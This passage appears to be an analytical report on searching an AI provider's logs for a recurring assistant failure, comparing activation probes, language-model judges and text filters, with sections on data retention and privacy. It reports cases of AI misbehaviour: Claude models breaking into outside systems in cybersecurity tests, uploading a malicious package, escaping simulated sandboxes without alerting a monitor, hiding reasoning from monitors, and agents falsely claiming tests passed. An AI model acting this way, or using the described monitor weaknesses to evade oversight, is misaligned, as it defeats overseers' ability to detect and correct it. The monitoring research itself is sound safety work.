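Other tools turn activations into statements about a person. A natural language autoencoder could reveal a user's gender or occupation if the model had inferred it. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* cites earlier work that trained models to describe their beliefs about a user. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has trained probes to find tokens that contain personal information. A provider could use similar probes to avoid storing activations at those tokens, although later activations might still carry the information.

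### Retention terms and staff access

Investigators can replay a conversation only while its text exists. In 2025, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days by default. That year, Anthropic introduced a five-year retention period for consumers who let it train on their chats, and left the period at 30 days for those who didn't. If a conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy, the company could keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Companies revise these terms often, so an investigator has to check which ones apply to the logs.

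Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after serving them, except in cases such as when the law requires it. Anthropic's terms in 2025 still let it keep the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. Storing their activations at every token would be much harder to justify, because the activations would preserve most of what the provider had promised to delete.

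If zero-retention customers generate 20% of the hypothetical service's traffic and see failures at the usual rate, a later search would miss 20 of each day's 100 recurrences. A customer that keeps its own logs could send them back for scoring, if the provider offered this.

Permission to store a conversation doesn't necessarily let staff read it. Anthropic's policy in 2025 barred employees from reading conversations by default, with exceptions that included user feedback and enforcement of its usage policy. An invented delivery date is the assistant's mistake, so an exception for enforcing rules against customers may not cover investigating it. The provider should decide before an incident whether staff may read conversations in such cases, and ideally state this in terms that customers can read.

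Stored conversations may also reach people outside the company. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's objection to a court order that it give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other plaintiffs. A court might also demand activations from a provider that stored them for longer than text.

### Whether activations are personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology involved.

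The invented provider's activations are probably personal data even if nobody tries to recover text from them. The provider needs to link each match to an account so that it can contact the customer, and an activation, or even just a score, relates to an identifiable person when it is stored with an account number.

Recovery matters more once the provider has removed those links. In a 2025 case involving the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with direct identifiers removed can be personal data for one holder but not another, depending partly on whether the holder can identify the person. The same activations might therefore be personal data for the provider, which has the weights and logs, but not for a contractor who has neither and can't identify anyone from the activations.

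No regulator seems to have ruled directly on stored activations. Nikolaou and colleagues note that Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights aren't personal data. But that argument concerned what a model retains from its training data, not what it computes from a customer's prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that activations should have the same legal protection as the prompt. They are not legal authorities, but their experiments strongly support this position for activations at every token.

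A provider can legally search activations that are classed as personal data, but it needs a legal basis and a defined purpose, must delete the data when it no longer needs it, and faces stricter conditions for health information. It may also have to honour deletion requests, which means finding every copy, including those in search indexes and caches. For example, Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model features, saves the activations from users' searches so that results load faster next time.

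### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it protects | What it puts out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Search only within the retention window | Conversations older than the window | Recurrences whose logs have expired |
| Keep only scores | The wording of conversations | Past recurrences of any failure that had no probe at the time |
| Keep the query set but not the traffic | Almost all conversations outside the query set | Every recurrence before the query was ready |
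| Restrict who can open a match | Matched conversations, from most staff | Confirmation of any match that nobody may open |
| Report only totals | The identity of affected customers | Any way to contact those customers, and patterns too rare to report |

Searching within the retention window requires no new data store, but the provider has to finish before the relevant records are deleted. Suppose the window is 30 days and the failure began 90 days ago. Of about 9,000 recurrences, 6,000 have already been deleted, and the provider loses another 100 each day it spends building the query. If its terms allow, it could make a temporary copy of conversations with failed tool calls as soon as it confirms the incident. On the earlier assumptions, this would preserve 80% of the remaining recurrences and require copying 2% of the traffic.

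Probe scores reveal much less than activations, so the provider may be able to keep them longer. But reviewers can't tell a true match from a false one without the text. Adding probes also weakens the privacy protection, because hundreds of different scores for one conversation start to resemble a compressed activation.

If the provider keeps only the query set, it can score new conversations as it serves them and store only the matches. Even zero-retention customers could benefit, if their agreements allowed scoring and a general warning. But if the query took a week to build, the provider would miss the 700 recurrences from that week and all earlier ones.

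The query set also needs protection. Seven of its 10 examples came from forced timeouts, which don't have to involve real customers. The provider could replace the other three with similar cases about made-up parcels and patients. It should keep the text of all 10 for use with later model versions.

Restricting access reduces recall the least. The second filter already keeps people out of most flagged conversations. For the others, reviewers could start with just the assistant's claim and the record of tool calls, which are often enough to apply the definition. Opening the rest of the conversation could require a second person's approval and leave a permanent record. These restrictions would not protect conversations from a court order or an intruder with access to the underlying database.

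Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, is the best-known system for reporting only on groups of conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, and Clio groups similar summaries using text embeddings. The model then describes each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and finally checks the rest for anything that might identify a person. For safety investigations, Anthropic let authorised staff see more restricted results, but it excluded some customers with zero-retention agreements.

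Clio works well for learning what people use an assistant for, but much less well for finding a rare failure. A sample of one million conversations from the invented service would contain about 10 recurrences. Clio might scatter them among groups about parcels, blood tests and calendars, where nobody would notice them. If it grouped them together, the group might be dropped from the results for falling below the minimum size that protects individuals.

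The provider could instead run the full activation search and publish only the number of failures. If each customer contributes at most one case, adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 would give the total a standard privacy guarantee (differential privacy with *ε* = 1). A total near 100 would still be accurate enough to help the provider decide whether to fix the assistant. The total may be all the provider needs if the failures concern late parcels. But a customer who received an invented blood-test result needs to be told, and the provider can't do that without identifying their conversation.

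## Choosing between activation search and text classifiers

Keyword rules, text embeddings and language-model judges need only the text of a conversation, which the provider must have anyway to confirm a match. Activation search also needs a model's weights, and either a large store of sensitive activation vectors or enough compute to rerun the conversations through the model. It is worth using only if it finds recurrences that the text methods miss, or returns fewer false positives.

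### Five methods compared

The table gives rough figures for searching one day of the invented service's logs. The figures are based on 100 GPUs at $3.92 an hour, no stored activations, an embedding model with 600 million parameters, and a judge with 8 billion.

| Method | Confirmed examples needed | Time to first result | Cost | Access to weights | Failures that leave no trace in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
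| Keyword rules | 1 | Minutes | A few dollars | No | Misses them |
| Text-embedding search | 1 or more | Under an hour | About $65 | No | Misses them |
| Language-model judge | A written definition, and about 10 examples to test it | 2 to 3 hours | About $870 | No | Misses them |
| Probe | About 40 | Several days | $3,800 to $7,600 | Yes | Might find them |
| Activation search | 5 to 10, with counterexamples | About a day | $3,800 to $7,600 | Yes | Might find them |

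Keyword rules are a sensible first step because they cost little to run, but they miss a lot. A rule for "the database shows" would not match "your parcel is due on Thursday". Text embeddings handle different wording better, but they tend to match texts by topic, and in OBLIQ-Bench they missed most of the failures that GPT-5.2 could recognise. SAE features did better than embeddings on some collections of text, but they cost more to run.

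A judge is the easiest method to correct. If it confuses overconfident delivery dates with invented ones, someone can add a sentence to its instructions and test the new version the same afternoon, whereas a probe would need new labelled examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* recommends asking the model a question before reading its activations when compute is available, because the probe then learns from fewer examples.

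Kramár and colleagues point out that a probe reuses activations that a service has already computed, while checking every interaction with an equally capable language model could double the cost of the service. After an incident, activation search loses this advantage unless the provider stored the activations in advance, so the costs in the table include replaying the logs. Replaying a log through the invented 70-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as having a 70-billion-parameter judge read it, and about nine times as much as using the 8-billion-parameter judge.

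The judge's cost estimate covers only reading. Having it write several hundred tokens of reasoning about each conversation would cost considerably more, because models write more slowly than they read. An activation search that used an 8-billion-parameter reader model would cost about the same as the judge, but the reader would have no information that the judge lacks.

### Searches of real transcripts

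The main disclosed search for recurrences of a known AI failure relied on text. In July 2026, Anthropic reported the first three break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose the incidents quickly, the company used an agentic search, in which a language model decides what to look for and what to read.

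That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the set, and a fourth incident in it, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

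These were largely transcripts of evaluations and training runs, along with logs from subagents, so the search provides little evidence about customers' conversations. It does show how useful it can be to filter for a necessary condition. A model can't attack an outside system over the internet without connecting to it, so the first stage could look for signs of a connection and leave the harder question of whether an attack took place to Claude. The filter was extremely loose, passing on about 1.3 million transcripts for each of the seven test runs involved in the four incidents.

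Finding the four incidents again is weak evidence of high recall. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search, so they were not a random sample of all such incidents. Even with a random sample, finding four out of four would be compatible with a true recall of only 40%.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way on 252,557 real deployment sessions from two agent tools, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A strong language model takes a description of a bad behaviour and writes a program that looks for signs of it, such as tool errors, the arguments of a call, or events in a certain order. The program scans every session on ordinary processors, and a cheaper language model reads only the sessions the program flags. If the cheaper model rejects most of these, or the program flags too few, the strong model rewrites the program.

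The first version of the program worked for three of nine behaviours that were not in the system's catalogue, and revising it added another five. With the same token budget, the system confirmed more cases than either a keyword filter or a language model that read sessions directly. It collected 4,125 cases in total. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of 100 and agreed that the behaviour had occurred in 84 of them.

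The catalogue includes claims that tests passed when the agent had not run them. This is very close to the invented failure, and suggests that a program could find many recurrences by comparing the assistant's claims with the log. But Min and colleagues built their system to create tests for other models, and by default it stops after collecting 50 cases of a behaviour. They report how many of the cases it finds are real, but not how many it misses. They also exclude behaviours with no observable signal, since finding those would require a person or a language model to inspect every session.

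Some failures are visible only when someone compares several transcripts. For example, an attacker might split a ransomware attack into requests that each look harmless. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) describes Meerkat, which groups related transcripts and then has an agent inspect the groups, compare transcripts and look more closely at suspicious ones.

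In one test, six transcripts that together helped with biological misuse were hidden among roughly 600. Meerkat's average precision was 0.142, while a monitor that read one transcript at a time scored close to zero. An agent that searched without grouping the transcripts tended to fail on larger collections. In logs from CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Meerkat found nearly four times as many examples of cheating as previous audits had.

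An average precision of 0.142 is still low. An agentic search can also give different results each time it runs. On one hard case, Meerkat ranked the harmful transcripts better than chance in only one of ten runs at the lowest reasoning effort, and in five of ten when it used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. A provider that relies on this kind of search should run it more than once.

Meerkat would probably be more useful after the main search, when the provider has a few hundred matches and wants to know whether they share a cause, such as one customer's faulty database connection. Its test collections contained at most a few hundred transcripts, while the invented service adds 10 million conversations a day. A false tool report is also visible within a single conversation, so the main search doesn't need to combine evidence from several.

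### A strong result for probes

The best recent result in favour of activations comes from Reflection AI. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and replies that provide it. The probe reads activations from one layer of the company's Beam language model at every token and carries a running summary forward, so each score takes account of earlier tokens.

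The researchers split conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. They compared the probe with three language models that read the text, including Kimi K3. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set, then repeated the comparison with a 1% limit.

| Result on test data | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
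| Harmful chunks detected, 5% limit | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% limit | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations detected, 5% limit | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmful conversations detected, 1% limit | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged, 5% limit | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The large gap in the first row matters most for live monitoring, where the probe has to trigger at the right moment. For a log search, the provider mainly needs to know which conversations to open, and the two monitors identified these almost equally well at the 5% limit. The 1% limit is closer to what a log search needs, and the probe did clearly better there. It also beat the best text monitor at that limit, GLM-5.3 Flash, which detected 73.3% of harmful conversations.

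Still, the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labels from the same process that labelled the test data, while the text monitors were general-purpose models following written instructions. The monitors also gave each verdict in a single call, with little reasoning. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. On a separate set of isolated requests, all three text monitors did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

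The probe was weaker on deployment data. At the 1% limit, it detected 92.1% of harmful conversations from the researchers' simulated attacks but only 72.7% of those from deployment. At the 5% limit, it detected 92.5% of the harmful deployment conversations but also flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones.

With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe slowed output by 0.6% when it had its own GPU and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. The probe needs about 0.7 million operations per token, while replaying a token through Beam to recover a lost activation would take about 46 billion.

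### Why a million labels say little about five examples

Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 1,041,072 labelled chunks, of which 233,735 were harmful, and its accuracy was still improving at that amount of data. An investigator who has just confirmed an incident may have only five examples. A simple model shows how much difference having so few examples can make.

Suppose the failure shifts an activation by a vector of length 10, while everything else about a conversation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the 8,192 entries. The provider averages *n* failures and subtracts the average of the counterexamples, which it has estimated perfectly. The remaining error in the direction has a length of about √(8,192/*n*). The gap between the average scores of failures and harmless conversations, measured in standard deviations, is then

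separation = 10² / √(10² + 8,192/*n*)

| Confirmed failures | Separation | Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 24% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 58% |
| 40 | 5.7 | 99.6% |
| 233,735 | 10.0 | Almost 100% |

With five examples, most of the direction is noise, and the search misses three-quarters of the failures. A few dozen examples would make the same failure easy to find at the same layer. A good result from a well-trained probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but five examples may still be too few to locate it.

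The model overestimates the benefit of 40 examples because the noise in real activations isn't independent. Even averaging 500 parcel conversations wouldn't remove their shared topic. In the Iris results, a large training set from one source did not make up for a lack of variety. A probe trained on about 325,000 chunks from simulated attacks scored 0.698 on conversations from deployment and outside vendors, while one trained on slightly fewer chunks from all the sources scored 0.836. The score is a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 10%.

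Finding out how activation search performs with five examples requires testing it with five, ideally several times with different sets to see how much the results vary.

### Combining activations with text

Probes and text monitors may be most useful together. In their 2025 study of high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B and compared them with language models that read the text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe used roughly a millionth of the computation, excluding the computation needed to produce the activations, which the researchers assumed the service had already done.

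The probe then scored every conversation, the language model scored only a fraction of them, and the two scores were averaged for that fraction. The combination did better than either method alone for the same amount of computation. Adding a language model weaker than the probe also helped, which suggests the two methods make different mistakes.

The provider should send the language model the conversations with the highest probe scores. The researchers instead sent those with scores closest to the median, assuming the probe was least certain about them. That makes sense when half the conversations are high-stakes, as in their test data. In the invented service, the failure is so rare that almost all conversations near the median would be obviously harmless.

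Laboratories now use combinations like this to block misuse in real time. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly round-up of research, by January 2026 both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed systems that start with a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's approach. The first stage sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them, so a high rate of false positives is acceptable. This design, newer models and other improvements together cut the extra computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with an earlier classifier of similar robustness. Combining probes with separate text classifiers improved detection further.

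These systems look for kinds of misuse that the companies defined in advance and could collect many examples of, so their use isn't evidence that activation search works for a newly discovered fault. They also run while the activations are available, so they don't require replaying logs. In Anthropic's work on detecting jailbreaks, linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. For the invented service, that would be a text classifier with 1.4 billion parameters. It could read a day's logs for about $150, whereas replaying the logs to run the probe would cost up to $7,600. The classifier would need plenty of training data, as the probes did.

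### Failures that the text may not show

Activations are more useful when a transcript doesn't show what went wrong. Reasoning models usually write out some of their reasoning, and OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read this reasoning clearly outperformed those that saw only actions and final answers. However, there is growing evidence that the written reasoning is becoming less informative.

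In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release tests of models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

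A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from two tests. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. In the second, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

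The second result excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps.

The trend may well continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning as their pretraining improves. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect measures, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

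This suggests that text will become less reliable, but it doesn't show that activation search will make up for the loss, since both methods could get worse at the same time. The sandbox figures can't be used to compare the two methods because they describe a monitor with access to neither reasoning nor activations.

Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents allows a more direct comparison, although it covers only a few transcripts. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated as true. Evidence from activations suggested that some of the model's statements didn't match its internal state or overstated its confidence, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught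 the behaviour. The transcript also showed the model uploading a malicious package to a real public repository, so a reader could identify the harmful action without knowing what the model believed.

Activations can sometimes reveal things that a model never wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. But such tools can also seem to reveal more than they do. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* examines a related tool that answers questions about activations. About 600,000 of the tool's training examples involved identifying words near a given position, so a correct answer may only mean that the tool has recovered the surrounding text, which a text classifier could have used directly.

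Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers are working more urgently on monitors that inspect activations, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

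Activation search has its greatest potential advantage over text classifiers on failures that don't show in a conversation's text, but these are also the hardest to confirm. Reviewers can't check these matches by reading the conversation. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. That is feasible for a handful of serious incidents but not for 10,000 matches a day.

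### Choosing a method for the invented failure

A provider could work through the options in this order:

1. Check whether the log contains a record that can settle whether the failure occurred.
2. Find a condition that every recurrence must meet, or nearly every one, and use it to discard most of the traffic.
3. Have a language-model judge apply the written definition to the rest.
4. Test this process on confirmed failures, matched counterexamples and planted cases, and find out at which step it loses any recurrences.
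5. If a person can recognise the missed cases from the log, improve the filter or the judge. If nobody can, try activation search.
6. Compare activation search with the judge on the same conversations and with the same amount of review time.

When a model reports a tool result it never received, comparing its answer with the tool log exposes the mismatch directly, whereas an activation might contain a trace of it. This comparison may therefore detect the failure better than activation search or a judge that relies only on its general impression of the conversation.

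A simple program can find failed tool calls, but it can't determine whether a sentence reports a result. The provider could ask a judge to list each claim that the assistant attributes to a tool and copy the part of the log that supports it. Software can then check whether the copied text appears in a tool result from before the claim. If the judge finds no support or the check fails, the conversation goes to a reviewer. The check catches invented evidence, but the judge could still copy a real result that doesn't support the claim.

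Suppose the filter keeps all 200,000 conversations with a failed tool call, which contain 80 of the day's 100 recurrences. To catch some of the other 20, it also keeps 500,000 conversations with no tool call in which the assistant used a phrase such as "I checked" or "the system shows", and these contain another 15. The judge would then read 700,000 conversations, or 7% of the traffic, including 95 of the 100 recurrences. Running a judge with 8 billion parameters on these conversations would cost about $61.

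If the judge flags 90% of the failures and 0.1% of the harmless conversations, reviewers get about 86 real cases and 700 false ones, which would take 39 hours to read. The earlier activation search of the whole day's traffic found 80 recurrences and would take about 500 hours to review.

Much of that improvement comes from the filter. An activation search of the same 700,000 conversations, with the same error rates as before, would find 76 recurrences and 700 false matches. The replay would cost about $530. The judge may do worse than assumed, because the filter leaves it with unusually confusing conversations, many of them honest reports of a failed call. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce 7,000 false cases, and the provider should have a stronger model read the flagged conversations before people do.

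The log check can also miss failures. If the shipping database returned a tracking number but no delivery date, a program that looks only for failed calls would classify the call as successful and discard the conversation. To catch this, the judge would have to compare the content of the result with the claim, which means reading many more conversations. The check also fails if the log leaves out tool results, because every honest report would then look invented. The provider can detect that problem by running the check on conversations where it knows the tool worked.

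After this, the provider could run activation search on the conversations that the judge cleared, starting with those that contain a failed tool call. Replaying a day's worth of these would cost about $150. If the search finds invented results, the provider should add them to its test cases and consider searching more widely. If reviewers read the 200 highest-ranked conversations and find no new failures, the provider would do better to spend the money on a stronger judge or on checking the conversations that the filter discarded.
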